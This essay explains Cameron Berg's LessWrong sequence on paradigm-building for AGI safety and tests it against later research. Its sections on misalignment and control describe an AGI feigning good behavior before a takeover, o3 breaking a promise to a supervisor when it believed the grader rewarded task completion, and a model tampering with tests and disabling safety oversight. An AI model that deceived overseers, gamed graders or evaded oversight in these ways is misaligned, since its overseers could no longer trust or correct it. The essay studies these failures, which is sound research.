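# Cameron Berg's "Paradigm-Building for AGI Safety Research"

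## The goal of the sequence and its five questions

*Paradigm-Building for AGI Safety Research* (2022) is a sequence of nine posts by Cameron Berg on LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI risk. It is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which Berg means an AI that can efficiently achieve goals across a wide range of domains, whether or not it reaches human level. The posts set out a framework for research on keeping such a system safe, consisting of a goal for the field and five questions that researchers would have to answer to reach it. Berg aimed to work out which questions to ask and left the answers to others.

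In early 2022 Berg was finishing a degree in cognitive science at Yale. He had just completed the ML Alignment Theory Scholars program, which trains new researchers. There he worked under Evan Hubinger and wrote a long post on brains and AI, *Theoretical Neuroscience For Alignment Theory* (2021). But he called the sequence his first major contribution to alignment work. LessWrong dates the sequence 31 January 2022, and Berg published the last four posts one a day from 12 to 15 February.

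The sequence begins with a short introduction. The second post, *Paradigm-building from first principles*, derives the field's goal. Its title is easy to confuse with the title of the sequence. The remaining posts are an overview of the five questions, one post on each question, and a conclusion.

### A field without a paradigm

The word "paradigm" in this sense comes from Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher who wrote *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. Kuhn used it in two ways. Broadly, a paradigm is everything the members of a scientific community share, from techniques to values. More narrowly, it is a single achievement, such as Newton's *Principia*, that later researchers take as their model. Either way, a paradigm gives scientists puzzles to solve and tools for solving them. A field is preparadigmatic when it has no paradigm yet and its members still disagree about what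 they are studying and how to approach it.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who writes on LessWrong, has said that AGI safety is preparadigmatic, and Berg agrees. Berg divides research into three stages. Researchers first work out what phenomenon they want to understand, then which questions to ask about it, then what the answers are. The last stage often needs new instruments, as biology needed the microscope. A preparadigmatic field has not yet reached that stage. Berg's sequence attempts the first two stages and focuses mostly on the second. He offers it as a companion to Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles*, an earlier sequence on why AGI might threaten humanity.

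Kuhn's scheme needs some adapting to fit AGI safety, because he wrote mostly about sciences that try to find out how the world works, whereas people in AGI safety want to bring about or prevent a particular outcome. Berg makes this point in a comment on another LessWrong post, where he says a paradigm for alignment must include a plan for preventing a catastrophe as well as a model of reality. That helps explain why his framework, unlike a paradigm for chemistry, ends with questions about implementation and deadlines.

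Koen Holtman, another alignment researcher, objected to the label "preparadigmatic". He does not belong to effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and then do it. In a comment on the second post, he argued that the use of the label reveals more about that movement than about the alignment problem. He had met it almost only on LessWrong and its sister forums, and in courses that effective altruists had written.

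Holtman thought the incentives there all favored remaining preparadigmatic. Readers heavily upvoted posts about the lack of a paradigm, or about the first tentative steps in a new one, but seldom did the same for posts that picked a paradigm and used it to design an actual safety mechanism. Several funders had said they wanted preparadigmatic research, which gives their grantees a reason never to move past that stage. And anyone who rejects every existing paradigm as hopeless doesn't have to examine the policy proposals that come out of one. Holtman found this suspiciously convenient for the movement, since arguments over policy could split it and upset its donors.

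This is one reader's impression, not backed by a count of posts or grants, and a convenient label can still be accurate. Under the same post, another commenter suggested that interpretability (the study of what goes on inside neural networks) had a paradigm, while the theoretical work on agents at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute did not. Holtman replied that the institute's work had one too, inside a different tribe. Here Holtman concedes a good deal to Wentworth and Berg, because Kuhn described a science before its first paradigm in roughly this way, as several schools, each with its own concepts and none able to win over the others. Holtman's complaint about neglect still stands, because the lack of an agreed paradigm is a poor excuse for ignoring results from the ones that exist.

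Researchers, especially theorists, still use the label. *Does your paradigm beget new, good, paradigms?*, a short LessWrong post, quotes Wentworth's guess that the right paradigm for alignment is "maybe 3" paradigms away. *Pre-paradigmatic*, a wiki entry from the research group Dovetail, applies the word to alignment generally and to agent foundations (the mathematical study of what agents and goals are) in particular. It adds that researchers agree on a cluster of problems but not on the concepts and methods for solving them. Cognitive scientists have voiced a similar worry without Kuhn's vocabulary. The abstract of *The cognitive science of AI alignment* (2026) describes alignment as "poorly understood".

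Much alignment research today, however, improves and tests existing models with methods that many groups share, such as training on human feedback, interpretability and safety evaluations. This looks much like what Kuhn called normal science, which is routine puzzle-solving within a paradigm. So "preparadigmatic" describes the theory of very capable future agents better than it describes most of the field's daily work.

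### From effective altruism to existential risk

Berg begins his derivation with effective altruism because the movement funds much of the field. He names Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute and the Long-Term Future Fund, which has also given him a grant. He reasons that if the movement is a large part of why AGI safety research exists, someone should spell out how its principles lead to this research.

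Berg reduces those principles to two aims, making things as good as possible and keeping them that way for as long as possible. AGI bears on both. It might help solve poverty, disease, war and climate change. Berg cites an estimate from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* that an AGI able to give everyone a respectable standard of living would be worth roughly $13,500 trillion today. AGIs might also be able to flourish themselves, which would make them moral patients, beings whose welfare counts for its own sake. Berg thinks effective altruists would then have to agree that, other things being equal, a world with trillions of thriving AGIs is better than one without them.

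The possible harms mirror the benefits. People with good intentions could lose control of an AGI, perhaps because they gave it a badly specified goal. In the standard example, an AI told to make paperclips turns everything it can reach into paperclips. An AGI could also fall under the control of people with bad intentions. Finally, an AGI that can flourish can presumably also suffer. Berg argues that if its builders never check for this, they will probably make it suffer at least some of the time. That would be wrong in itself and could also be dangerous, since a mistreated AGI may learn to see people as a threat.

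So far the argument yields only a rather bland instruction to seek the benefits and avoid the harms. Longtermism narrows it. This is the view that people who will live in the far future matter morally and that present choices should take them into account. On that view, the worst events are those that would eliminate the long-term future altogether, as an asteroid or an out-of-control AGI could. Berg cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who in *The Precipice* ranks AI as the largest existential risk of this century. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's future. Berg concludes that AGI safety researchers should, at a minimum, look for the frameworks and technical proposals most likely to reduce existential risk from AGI.

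Few people need effective altruism to accept this conclusion, since even someone who cares only about people now alive has ample reason to want to avoid extinction. It matters more that the derivation leaves out the welfare of AGIs. A future in which humanity prospers while enormous numbers of its AGIs suffer could satisfy the minimum goal, although Berg has just said that unknowingly building such AGIs would probably be a moral catastrophe.

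Berg calls the focus on existential risk coherent and compelling but philosophically incomplete, because avoiding collapse is far from getting the best that AGI could offer. He guesses that effective altruists who work on AGI divide their effort about 90-10 between avoiding the worst outcomes and securing the best ones. He doesn't know the right split, but is confident that this isn't it. He claims that safety research alone won't tell effective altruists everything they should want to know about AGI, but he doesn't ask AGI safety itself to change course.

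That confidence is hard to justify from what he offers. The 90-10 figure is an impression. Even if it is accurate, the best split is the one at which an extra researcher would do the same amount of good on either side, and Berg estimates neither amount. If extinction is likely enough, and would prevent every other good outcome, a 90-10 split might even put too many researchers in the second program.

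Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* contains some of the missing argument. Forethought argues that very fast AI progress would force people to make many hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession, including how to treat digital beings and how to use new chances to improve the quality of life. It also argues that people can't always leave these decisions to later AI systems, so some of the preparation has to happen now. This supports Berg's general direction but doesn't provide a ratio.

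### Whose goals should an AGI share?

People usually describe the safety problem as the need to align an AGI's goals with those of humans, and Berg asks which humans. He distinguishes collective alignment, with humanity as a whole, from individual alignment, with whoever programs, owns or controls the AGI. He concludes that neither is enough.

Berg thinks collective alignment fails because humanity is not aligned with itself. Reasonable people disagree about abortion, freedom of speech and how far to regulate markets. If an AGI facilitated abortion, restricted speech and regulated trade, it would match some people's values and violate others', so Berg regards the question of whether it is aligned with humanity as ill-formed. He adds that this need not mean moral relativism, since some people may simply be wrong, but nobody has settled who gets to tell them so. He also cites the Moral Machine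 experiment, which asked people in many countries whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. Across cultures, they preferred sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old, but by Berg's account they agreed on little else.

Individual alignment is easier to imagine, but it fails for another reason. Berg supposes that OpenAI, DeepMind and the US Department of Defense each build an AGI at about the same time, and that each AGI perfectly shares its maker's goals. The three AGIs would almost certainly not be aligned with one another. If the Department wants lasting American supremacy, its AGI shares that goal and might start wars or crash rival economies to achieve it. Companies often put profit first, politicians want to stay in power, and individuals chase status, so an AGI that faithfully serves any of them could also endanger everyone else.

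Berg therefore splits the task in two. The AGI alignment problem is the technical one of making the AGI share its supervisor's goals. The human alignment problem is to make sure that the people who build or direct an AGI give it goals that do not threaten humanity. That requires lasting changes in what people value, and Berg expects it to need different skills.

Berg thinks the second problem is not trivial, even if nobody at OpenAI or the Department of Defense wants humanity to go extinct. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in the 1960s that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, and Berg sees control over such a machine as an extreme test of character. He knows of no company, government or person that would reliably pass it by default, though he believes the right interventions could change this.

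The reply is stronger than Berg allows, at least against his first argument. People who disagree about abortion can still agree that they don't want humanity to die out. Berg's own standard for human alignment relies on that shared preference, since it requires only that an AGI which adopts its builder's values pose negligible existential risk. So his case against collective alignment shows that no AGI can satisfy everyone about everything, but not that humanity has no common goals worth giving to a machine.

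The example of the three AGIs is stronger. Their makers may all sincerely want to avoid extinction and still raise the risk of it, because each also has another goal that puts it in conflict with the others. In that case, wanting to avoid extinction is not enough, and the human alignment problem is real.

### The five questions and their order

With the goal in place, Berg asks what researchers would need to know to reach it. His five questions, in plain words, are these:

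1. What kind of learning architecture will AGI have?
2. What bad outcomes is that architecture most likely to produce?
3. What control proposals would make those outcomes less likely?
4. How can people get these proposals put into practice?
5. How long will it be before someone develops AGI?

Berg uses "control" to mean any method for lowering the expected risks, including attempts to align the AGI. Berg returns to the human alignment problem under the second question, treating flawed human goals as one source of bad outcomes and giving a more formal account of misalignment.

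Berg calls the list hierarchical, meaning that each question builds on the answer to the one before it. Suppose a researcher expects AGI to learn by reinforcement, from rewards for its actions. One bad outcome would be an AGI that finds a way to collect the reward without doing the job. A control proposal might then be for people to inspect how the AGI works as well as how much reward it earns, and the fourth question becomes how to persuade a company to pay for the inspections. A different answer to the first question could change all the later answers. Because the possibilities multiply quickly, Berg regards working through them all as a job for the whole field. For example, three candidate architectures, with four bad outcomes each and five control proposals for each outcome, make 60 combinations.

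The timeline question is the exception because its wording doesn't depend on the answer to the fourth question, as Berg explains in *Question 5*. The two answers are still connected, because an AGI far above human level should take longer to build than one below it. The role of the timeline question is to establish how quickly researchers need to answer the other four.

Berg thinks researchers can make progress on later questions before settling the earlier ones, and he wants them to start on all five as soon as possible. For example, someone can study why companies skip safety measures without knowing exactly which measures they will skip.

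Berg suggests two ways to read the framework. He intends it as a prescription, in which the goal limits which research programs make sense and the questions show how. It can also be read as a rough prediction of the field's path from its present state to success, with each question as a checkpoint. The prediction is loose enough to fit most possible histories, but it would fail if someone found a way to make AGI safe that never depended on how the AGI learns. Wentworth hopes to find a theory this general.

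## Predicting how AGI will learn and what could go wrong

Berg starts with how an AGI will learn because he thinks people can't control something without understanding how it works. He compares the situation to a recurring dream in which he has to land a falling plane but doesn't understand the cockpit controls. For him, understanding an AGI means knowing the general strategies it uses to solve problems. Those strategies come from its learning algorithms, which turn a system that can't do a task into one that can. Because AGI doesn't exist yet, researchers have to work from predictions about how it will learn.

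The premise doesn't always hold, since a glass tank holds most sea creatures and its builder doesn't need to know how fish learn. Berg uses this example himself in *Question 2*, and adds that octopuses are clever enough to get out. So the need for understanding seems to grow with intelligence, which helps his case. But an octopus's keeper mostly needs to know what it can do, such as squeeze through a small gap, and much less about how it learned to do it. Berg grants that some problems and solutions may apply to any AGI, however it learns. He expects others to depend on the type of learning, and thinks researchers will have to deal with both.

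### Three axes

Berg defines an AGI's "learning architecture" by its position on three axes. One is the type of algorithm at the AGI's foundation, with supervised learning (SL) and reinforcement learning (RL) as the main candidates. He distinguishes the two by whether a decision changes the next problem the system faces.

Learning to read handwritten digits is a case of supervised learning (SL) because the program solves many separate problems. How it labels one image doesn't affect which image comes next. Learning to get through a maze is reinforcement learning (RL) because the program has to solve a sequence of problems that its own choices partly create. For example, a left turn might lead to another junction and a right turn to a dead end.

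The mathematics of many RL methods reflects this. Berg mentions the Bellman equation, which in a simple maze is V(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + γV(s′)]. V(s) is the value of being at position s, r(s, a) is the immediate reward for move a, s′ is the position it leads to, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. If the move that reaches the exit earns 1, other moves earn nothing, and γ is 0.9, then junctions one, two and three moves from the exit are worth 1, 0.9 and 0.81. Each junction's value depends on the value of the next one, whereas in digit recognition the error on one image doesn't depend on the program's answer to another.

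An AGI could use both kinds of learning. If it used SL to model the world and RL to choose actions within that model, Berg would call RL the foundation. He also allows for algorithms that fit neither description or that nobody has invented. His chart orders the types from most to least familiar, with SL first and unknown algorithms last. He admits that familiarity is a contrived measure, but it matters for safety.

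The next axis is how much of its learning the AGI does after deployment, from none to nearly all. Berg's example of offline learning is Tesla's self-driving software, as he described it in 2022. Tesla trained a model and sent the finished version to its cars, which did not update it as they drove. His example of online learning is the brain. A person who hears a new name can learn it immediately, and it's hard to say when a brain is "deployed".

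The last axis is the level of general intelligence. Dolphins hunt with complex tactics, use tools and carry out multi-stage plans, so Berg counts them as generally intelligent, though less so than people. He thinks people wrongly equate general intelligence with superintelligence.

Berg uses the first two axes to show why safety researchers sometimes talk past each other. Those who study "prosaic" AGI, built with roughly current methods, tend to imagine mostly supervised, mostly offline systems, while those who expect AGI to resemble the brain tend to imagine online RL. *The Oak Architecture*, a talk at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, proposes an online RL system that builds a model of its world and whose components all keep learning.

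A reader objected in the comments that SL and RL are not architectures. The terms more commonly refer to types of problem or system. An SL system classifies inputs or predicts answers, and an RL system acts as an autonomous agent. In theory, engineers can build either without machine learning. An architecture is something like a deep neural network that learns by backpropagation (a method for calculating how to adjust each connection to reduce error), and engineers can use the same network for both SL and RL. The reader suggested that Berg's first question was really about the type of AGI system.

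The reader is right about the usage, and this matters for more than vocabulary. If one network can go through both kinds of training, an AGI's position on Berg's first axis can change while the network's design stays the same.

### Where language models fall

This is how developers now build large language models. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of six open models, describes the usual first stage, pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in text from the web, code, mathematics and scientific literature. A wrong guess has no effect on the text that follows, so this is SL by Berg's test. Pretraining also gives the model most of its knowledge.

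The answer changes once someone uses the model. The model learned from separate problems, but now each token it produces becomes part of the input for the next one. If it begins a response with "No", it has to continue from there.

Singhal, Jennings and colleagues at NVIDIA report in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) that frontier models now go through a stage between pretraining and post-training, because pretraining includes almost no examples of an AI acting as an agent. Their version of this stage uses long stretches of software-engineering data, plus a small share of records showing agents at work. The model still predicts fixed text, but some of that text shows one decision leading to another.

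RL comes next, often alternating with more SL. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, gives the published recipe for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Its developers first trained it on a small set of worked examples of reasoning and then applied large-scale RL. They used the resulting model's best outputs as examples for another round of SL and finished with more RL. The second round of SL is awkward for Berg's test because the examples are fixed by the time the model learns from them, but an earlier version of the same model wrote them.

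RL has also changed. *Miles v0.1* (2026), a report on software for training large models, contrasts the older practice of rewarding short, single responses with current RL, in which a model acts over many turns, uses tools and affects an external environment. In the older practice, an answer to one prompt had no effect on the next prompt, so under Berg's test the training would be sequential if one counts tokens, but a series of separate problems if one counts answers.

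| Stage | What the model learns from | Does an output change the next problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The actual next token | No |
| SL on example answers | A complete answer | No, though an earlier version of the model may have written it |
| RL on single answers | A reward for each answer | Yes from token to token, no from prompt to prompt |
| RL on agentic tasks | A reward for the task | Yes |
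| Ordinary use | Nothing, if the model stays fixed | Yes |

Berg's test treats two distinctions as one. The first is whether the feedback is a correct answer or a reward, and the second is whether decisions affect later problems. These distinctions coincide for a maze or a set of digits, but often don't for a language model.

Berg's idea of a foundational algorithm doesn't settle the matter either. A language-model agent gets most of its knowledge from supervised learning, while reinforcement learning (RL) trains it to carry out long tasks. This resembles Berg's own example of an AGI founded on RL, but he would also have called it prosaic AGI, which he placed toward the supervised end of his first axis in 2022. Prosaic AI has since moved away from that end, so his chart needs to be redrawn.

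### The right goal, in the right way, for the right reasons

Berg's second question is what could go wrong. He begins with risks that don't depend much on how the AGI learns, the most important of which is misalignment. He assumes that people will build AGIs to achieve goals, and defines misalignment in terms that fit any architecture. An AGI is outer aligned if it achieves the goal in the right way, and inner aligned if it does so for the right reasons.

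Berg's main example is an AGI whose goal is to raise living standards in the developing world. If it introduces good economic policies because they make people richer without making others poorer, it is fully aligned.

Suppose instead that the AGI makes a few people very rich. In a country of a million people who each earn $1,000 a year, if ten of them start earning an extra $100 million a year each, average income doubles, although the other 999,990 are no better off. The AGI has achieved the goal by the measure it was using, but in a way nobody intended, so it is outer misaligned.

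In the last version, the AGI introduces the good policies to gain people's trust, which will help it take control of humanity later. This AGI is inner misaligned, which is harder to catch because it behaves exactly as an aligned AGI would until the takeover.

Many alignment researchers instead use "outer alignment" to mean that the training objective captures what people want, and "inner alignment" to mean that the trained system adopts that objective. Berg's definitions describe the finished AGI's behavior and motives, which makes them easier to apply to an unknown architecture but less useful for identifying where in training a fault arose. He accepts that, even with general definitions, researchers still have to work out what inner misalignment would look like inside each plausible type of AGI, as Evan Hubinger did for prosaic AGI with an account of trained systems that pursue their own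 goals and deceive their trainers.

An AGI can be aligned in both senses and still be dangerous if someone asks it for a bioweapon. Berg therefore adds a third condition, that the goal itself be right, and calls the combination comprehensive alignment. This brings in the human alignment problem, because a person chooses the goal. To choose well, the person needs some safe goals to choose from, a way to find the safest, and the willingness to use it. Berg lists four ways to fail, which a government that fears a biological attack can illustrate:

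1. None of the goals under consideration is safe. The government considers only different bioweapons with which to retaliate.
2. The person doesn't compare the goals for safety. The government has vaccine research on its list too, but picks whatever it can do fastest.
3. The person compares them badly. The government's risk assessment leaves out accidental leaks.
4. The person compares them well and ignores the result. The assessment favors vaccines, and the government orders the weapon anyway.

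The distinctions are useful because the failures have different remedies. Better risk assessment, for example, would help with the third but not the fourth. Berg considers human misalignment nearly independent of how an AGI learns, though the same reckless goal might be more dangerous in one kind of AGI than another. His scheme fits a single person making a single choice, but a language model's goals come from its examples, its rewards, its developer's instructions and its user's requests, so a bad goal can also emerge from the combination without anyone choosing it.

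### Does the type of learning predict the type of failure?

Berg also conjectures about risks that depend on architecture. He thinks RL may make inner misalignment more likely. Inner misalignment often involves deception, and he reasons that a system probably needs a complex, explicit representation of what it values in order to hide its real motives, and that RL systems are the most likely to have one.

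Berg expects more outer misalignment with SL. A reward function can probably specify which ways of reaching the goal are wrong, whereas an SL system gets only labeled examples and a loss function, the formula that scores its errors. Better loss functions might help, and he points to existing ones that penalize a model for fitting its training data too closely.

An experiment at Apollo Research and OpenAI gives the first conjecture some support. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a capabilities-focused RL run that included no safety training. They wanted to know whether the model was following its developers' intentions or the preferences of the grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. The two normally agree, so the model's behavior doesn't reveal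 which it is following.

The researchers separated them by changing what the model believed. They trained two copies of a saved version on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and company leaders want honesty. In the other, these preferences are swapped. Both copies then got a coding task that they couldn't finish without a restricted tool, and had to promise a supervisor not to use it.

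A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, but only 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version the rates were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during RL.

In Højmark and colleagues' tests on harmless matters of coding style, the grader's influence tended to grow during RL, while that of other authorities changed much less. This suggests that the later version had not simply absorbed the documents better.

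This is close to inner misalignment in Berg's sense. The late version looks honest when it believes honesty is rewarded, but its honesty mostly disappears when that belief changes. The experiment doesn't establish Berg's explanation, because it measured behavior and did not test for an explicit representation of value. It also covered only one RL run, with no comparison to a similar amount of SL.

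Supervised systems can go wrong in the same way. Højmark and colleagues mention a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognize which hospital had taken an X-ray instead of the signs of disease. It gave right answers for the wrong reason, without deception. Their companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), describes using SL to make three versions of another model, trained to favor the user, the grader or OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks, each version followed the authority it had been trained to favor. So SL can produce a model that serves its grader if the examples teach it to, whereas in the o3 run the tendency grew as a side effect of training for capabilities.

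Berg's second conjecture is less well supported. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used SL to train GPT-4o on bad advice in a single field, such as car maintenance. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, such as suggesting a bank robbery to a user who asked for quick ways to make money. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The team also produced it with RL, by rewarding o3-mini for inaccurate answers. Wang and colleagues point out that a reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written example. This counts against Berg's idea that rewards can describe wrong ways more precisely. They can do so only if the designers anticipate the wrong ways and the grader detects them.

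In another of their experiments, a model from the o3-mini family learned to program by RL with a grader that did not detect when the model tampered with the tests of its code. By the end of training, the model was cheating about 80% of the time, while a copy trained with a stricter grader almost never tried to cheat. Passing a test by altering it is a plain case of outer misalignment, and here RL produced it. Both copies scored 0% on the main test for broad misalignment, but the cheating model was more likely to answer confidently when it lacked the tools to find the answer, and more likely to disable safety oversight that got in the way of its task.

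Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) later reproduced emergent misalignment in *An Emergent Mirage*, but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the training data. Models had also seemed to recover quickly after a little good training, but most of that effect disappeared when the team controlled for response length. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that after common fixes, such as adding harmless examples, models can pass the standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt contains certain cues.

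These findings weaken any claim about how easily bad training spreads, but they don't justify Berg's pairing of SL with outer misalignment, since both kinds of learning have produced both kinds of failure. In several of these cases, the quality of the feedback seems to matter more than its type. The X-rays didn't distinguish signs of disease from signs of the hospital, and the weak grader didn't distinguish working code from altered tests.

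### Learning after deployment and greater intelligence

Berg is more confident that online learners are harder to make safe. With an offline AGI, researchers have to make one final version safe, and they can study it before release. An online AGI keeps changing, so researchers have to anticipate the many versions it might become in all the situations it might encounter. He thinks making it safe is more like raising a child than engineering a safe product.

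Most current systems are still offline in this sense. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, observe that developers typically train RL systems, freeze them and retrain them when their performance slips. One exception is Cursor Tab, a code-suggestion tool that handles over 400 million requests a day. Its developers use RL on users' reactions and complete a cycle of deployment and data collection every 1.5 to 2 hours. Around the clock, that would mean 12 to 16 versions a day, so a week-long safety evaluation would end about a hundred versions out of date.

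Behdin and colleagues nevertheless reject the view that frozen systems are safer. The world changes after deployment, partly because of what the system does, so a frozen system either gets worse or needs people to step in, and both carry risks. This exposes a weakness in Berg's contrast, because researchers may know the final version of an offline AGI but not all the situations it will face. However, an online AGI meets the same unknown situations while also changing, and Behdin and colleagues themselves recommend continual testing and a fallback system in case the learner behaves unexpectedly. Their argument gives good reasons to accept this extra safety problem but doesn't solve it.

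However, further learning needn't wipe out earlier safety training. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that language-model agents trained for safety and then for helpfulness kept about 84% of their gain in safety. This is only indirect evidence about Berg's prediction, because the researchers chose the later training, whereas an online AGI would learn from whatever it encountered.

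The distinction between online and offline learning has also become less clear. *RADE* (2026), a proposed framework for deploying language models safely, describes assistants that keep recent facts and users' preferences in a memory outside the model. Such an assistant can learn a name immediately, like the brain in Berg's example, while the model itself stays fixed. People can correct or delete an item in that memory without retraining, so this kind of learning is easier to undo than a change to the model. But the assistant's behavior can still change from day to day, and tests of the model alone could miss that. Berg's axis measures how much an AGI learns after deployment, but safety also depends on where the learning is stored and whether anyone can reverse it.

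Berg expects unfamiliar algorithms to make an AGI harder to control too, especially if AGIs design their own successors and people understand each generation less. Greater intelligence adds to the difficulty, since a dog poses hardly any existential risk but a superintelligent AGI might pose risks that people can't conceive of. Berg asks whether people are any better able to understand such risks than a chimpanzee is to understand climate change.

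Chimpanzees had no part in designing humans, but people will choose how to train at least the first AGIs and can test weaker versions along the way. If people can influence what a superintelligence tries to achieve, they may not need to foresee every plan it could devise. But the o3 results show how hard it can be to tell from a system's good behavior what it is trying to achieve, and a more intelligent system could be better at working out what its graders want to see.

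## Controlling AGI, getting the controls used, and estimating the time left

Berg's third question is which control proposals would make the expected bad outcomes less likely. He leaves the specific proposals to other researchers and treats Evan Hubinger's as the model to follow. He looks for conditions that any proposal would have to meet, whatever kind of AGI people build, and settles on interpretability and corrigibility.

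### Understanding an AGI and correcting it

The aim is comprehensive alignment, in which an AGI pursues the right goal, in the right way, for the right reasons. To achieve this deliberately, people must be able to find out what goals the AGI has, how it pursues them and why. Berg calls this interpretability and treats it as a problem of translating activity inside a computer or a brain into terms that people understand. People also need a way to fix any faults they find. Berg uses "corrigibility" to mean how readily a faulty goal, method or reason can be moved closer to the right one.

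Berg considers both necessary but not sufficient, even together. Someone who can inspect and adjust every part of a system still has to know which adjustments to make.

He rates interpretability and corrigibility by scope and by ease. Scope is a matter of which items they cover. In the earlier example of an AGI that raises living standards, its supervisors might know its goal because they wrote it, and its ways because they can read its policies, but have no idea of its reasons. Ease runs between two extremes:

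| | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | An AGI keeps redesigning itself and nobody has any idea what is going on inside it | The AGI explains its own decisions |
| Corrigibility | The AGI copies itself and uses the copy to overwrite people's changes | The AGI notices that it has learned to manipulate people, and corrects itself |

Most cases would fall somewhere between these, with translations that are partly reliable and corrections that take some effort.

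The best case for interpretability, in which the AGI explains itself, is less reassuring than it looks because Berg rates ease and accuracy on the same scale. The AGI's own explanation takes almost no effort to get, but it is accurate only if the AGI is honest. An AGI planning a takeover would presumably say that it only wanted to help the poor, much as o3 made promises and then broke them. A separate rating for accuracy would distinguish explanations that are easy to get from those that are accurate.

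Berg defines interpretability broadly, which makes the claim that it is necessary more plausible. The o3 experiment revealed something about the model's motives from its behavior alone. This counts as interpretability in Berg's sense, though many researchers reserve the word for work on a model's internals. Berg claims that people need interpretability to make alignment as likely as possible, and this can be true even if an AGI could turn out to be aligned by luck.

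Berg also applies both conditions to the human supervisor. People don't fully understand their own motives, and a vague goal is hard to improve. He therefore wants engineers to state precisely what they want and how the reward or loss function expresses it. Someone who wants to raise living standards but rewards the AGI for raising average income might notice the mismatch while writing this down.

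A supervisor can also be clear about a goal and still refuse to change it. They may not think the goal is risky, may care more about it than about the risk, or may hate being told they are wrong. Berg suspects this could be a more immediate problem than an AGI that resists correction. He has a point, since a company's leaders can overrule its safety researchers long before the company has an AGI that could resist them.

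### Control from the inside

Most control proposals assume that a programmer or another AI will correct the AGI. Berg thinks researchers have neglected the alternative, an AGI that supervises itself. People supervise themselves when, for example, they turn down chocolate cake for the sake of their health. Some algorithm in the adult brain presumably makes this possible, so such algorithms can exist. Berg warns that self-control may require self-awareness, which could create several new safety problems.

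Self-control could help an AGI stick to good goals, but people would still need a way to give it those goals and check them. A person who resists cake is following a goal they already have, and an AGI with the wrong goal could likewise use self-control to pursue it more effectively.

Koen Holtman agreed in the comments that researchers had neglected the idea. He thought this was because most discussion on LessWrong treated an AGI as an opaque object that somebody had set up to maximize a reward, a view in which control naturally comes from outside. The other approach treats an AGI as a computer program whose motivation and structure people can control completely, because they are writing it. Holtman said that most mainstream machine-learning researchers, and almost all roboticists, work this way.

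Holtman's own research is an example of the second approach. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) proposes an agent that builds a model of an imaginary world, works out the best action for that world, and then performs the same action in the real one. Designers can remove an unwanted incentive by choosing the imaginary world carefully.

Suppose an agent earns 10 points for finishing a task, there is a 50% chance that someone will press its stop button first, and the agent loses 1 point if it disables the button. An ordinary reward maximizer expects 5 points if it leaves the button alone and 9 if it disables it, so it disables the button. Now suppose the agent plans as if the button did nothing, although the button actually works. It then expects 10 points for leaving the button alone and 9 for disabling it, so it leaves the button alone and people can still stop it.

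Holtman uses the same method to design a terminal through which people can improve the agent's reward function, while suppressing the agent's incentive to manipulate them. Another design automatically stops the agent before an intelligence explosion, in which an AI rapidly makes itself more intelligent. In *Demanding and Designing Aligned Cognitive Architectures* (2021), he argues more generally that useful intelligence need not consist only of reward maximization, and that designers can add other parts that improve alignment.

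These designs are evidence against the assumption that any capable agent must resist its stop button. But they rely on a separate planner whose world model the designers can choose, and language-model agents usually have no such part. Their developers write the training program, and the training produces the motivation. OpenAI did not write code telling o3 to care more about its grader, for example. Holtman has acknowledged part of this problem. He estimates that corrigibility needs little extra engineering in current systems, but he also advises avoiding some RL methods. His approach is therefore most useful to developers who are willing to build their systems differently, which leads to Berg's next question.

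### Getting people to use the controls

Berg argues that even if researchers predict the right architecture, foresee its dangers and find methods that provably prevent them, humanity is still at risk unless the people who build AGI use those methods. Some safety researchers would leave this problem to governance specialists. Berg sympathizes, but he replies that the field's goal is to reduce existential risk, and a method doesn't reduce that risk unless developers use it. Wentworth, by contrast, expects implementation to be easy.

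Berg thinks getting the controls used is hard because so many people would have to cooperate. He quotes the alignment researcher Steve Byrnes, who describes thousands of AI researchers around the world who disagree about nearly everything and work without oversight, some of them in secret military labs. A lone programmer might also build an AGI.

One response is to outlaw running an AGI without proper controls. Berg considers such laws necessary but insufficient, since enforcing them could mean monitoring what everyone runs on their computers, and legislatures may move too slowly. He still sees some value in them because most people prefer not to break the law even if they are unlikely to get caught.

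Berg originally called these laws "totally unenforceable". A commenter objected that people use this idea as an excuse to stay out of policy, and pointed out that governments had worked hard to stop people from copying music and films. Berg softened the wording, but replied that anyone can still download almost any film for free. Film piracy is weak evidence about the limits of AI regulation, because training a leading AI model currently takes enormous data centers, which are much easier for a government to find than a laptop copying a film. The comparison would be more apt if AGI became cheap to build.

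Berg's model for success is the campaign against climate change. Over about thirty years, public pressure turned an obscure issue into one that governments sign treaties about. Some companies have promised to reach net-zero emissions a decade earlier than the Paris Agreement requires. He concludes from this that safety researchers should make their methods as painless as possible to adopt, which he calls facilitation, and help create financial, social and political incentives to adopt them.

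The easier a control method is to adopt, the less persuasion people need to use it. If a cheap device could fit on any smokestack and make greenhouse gases harmless, companies would need little persuasion to install it. Getting them to rethink how they use energy takes much more pressure. Berg expects the same trade-off for AGI, and thinks painless methods will probably be harder to devise and to guarantee.

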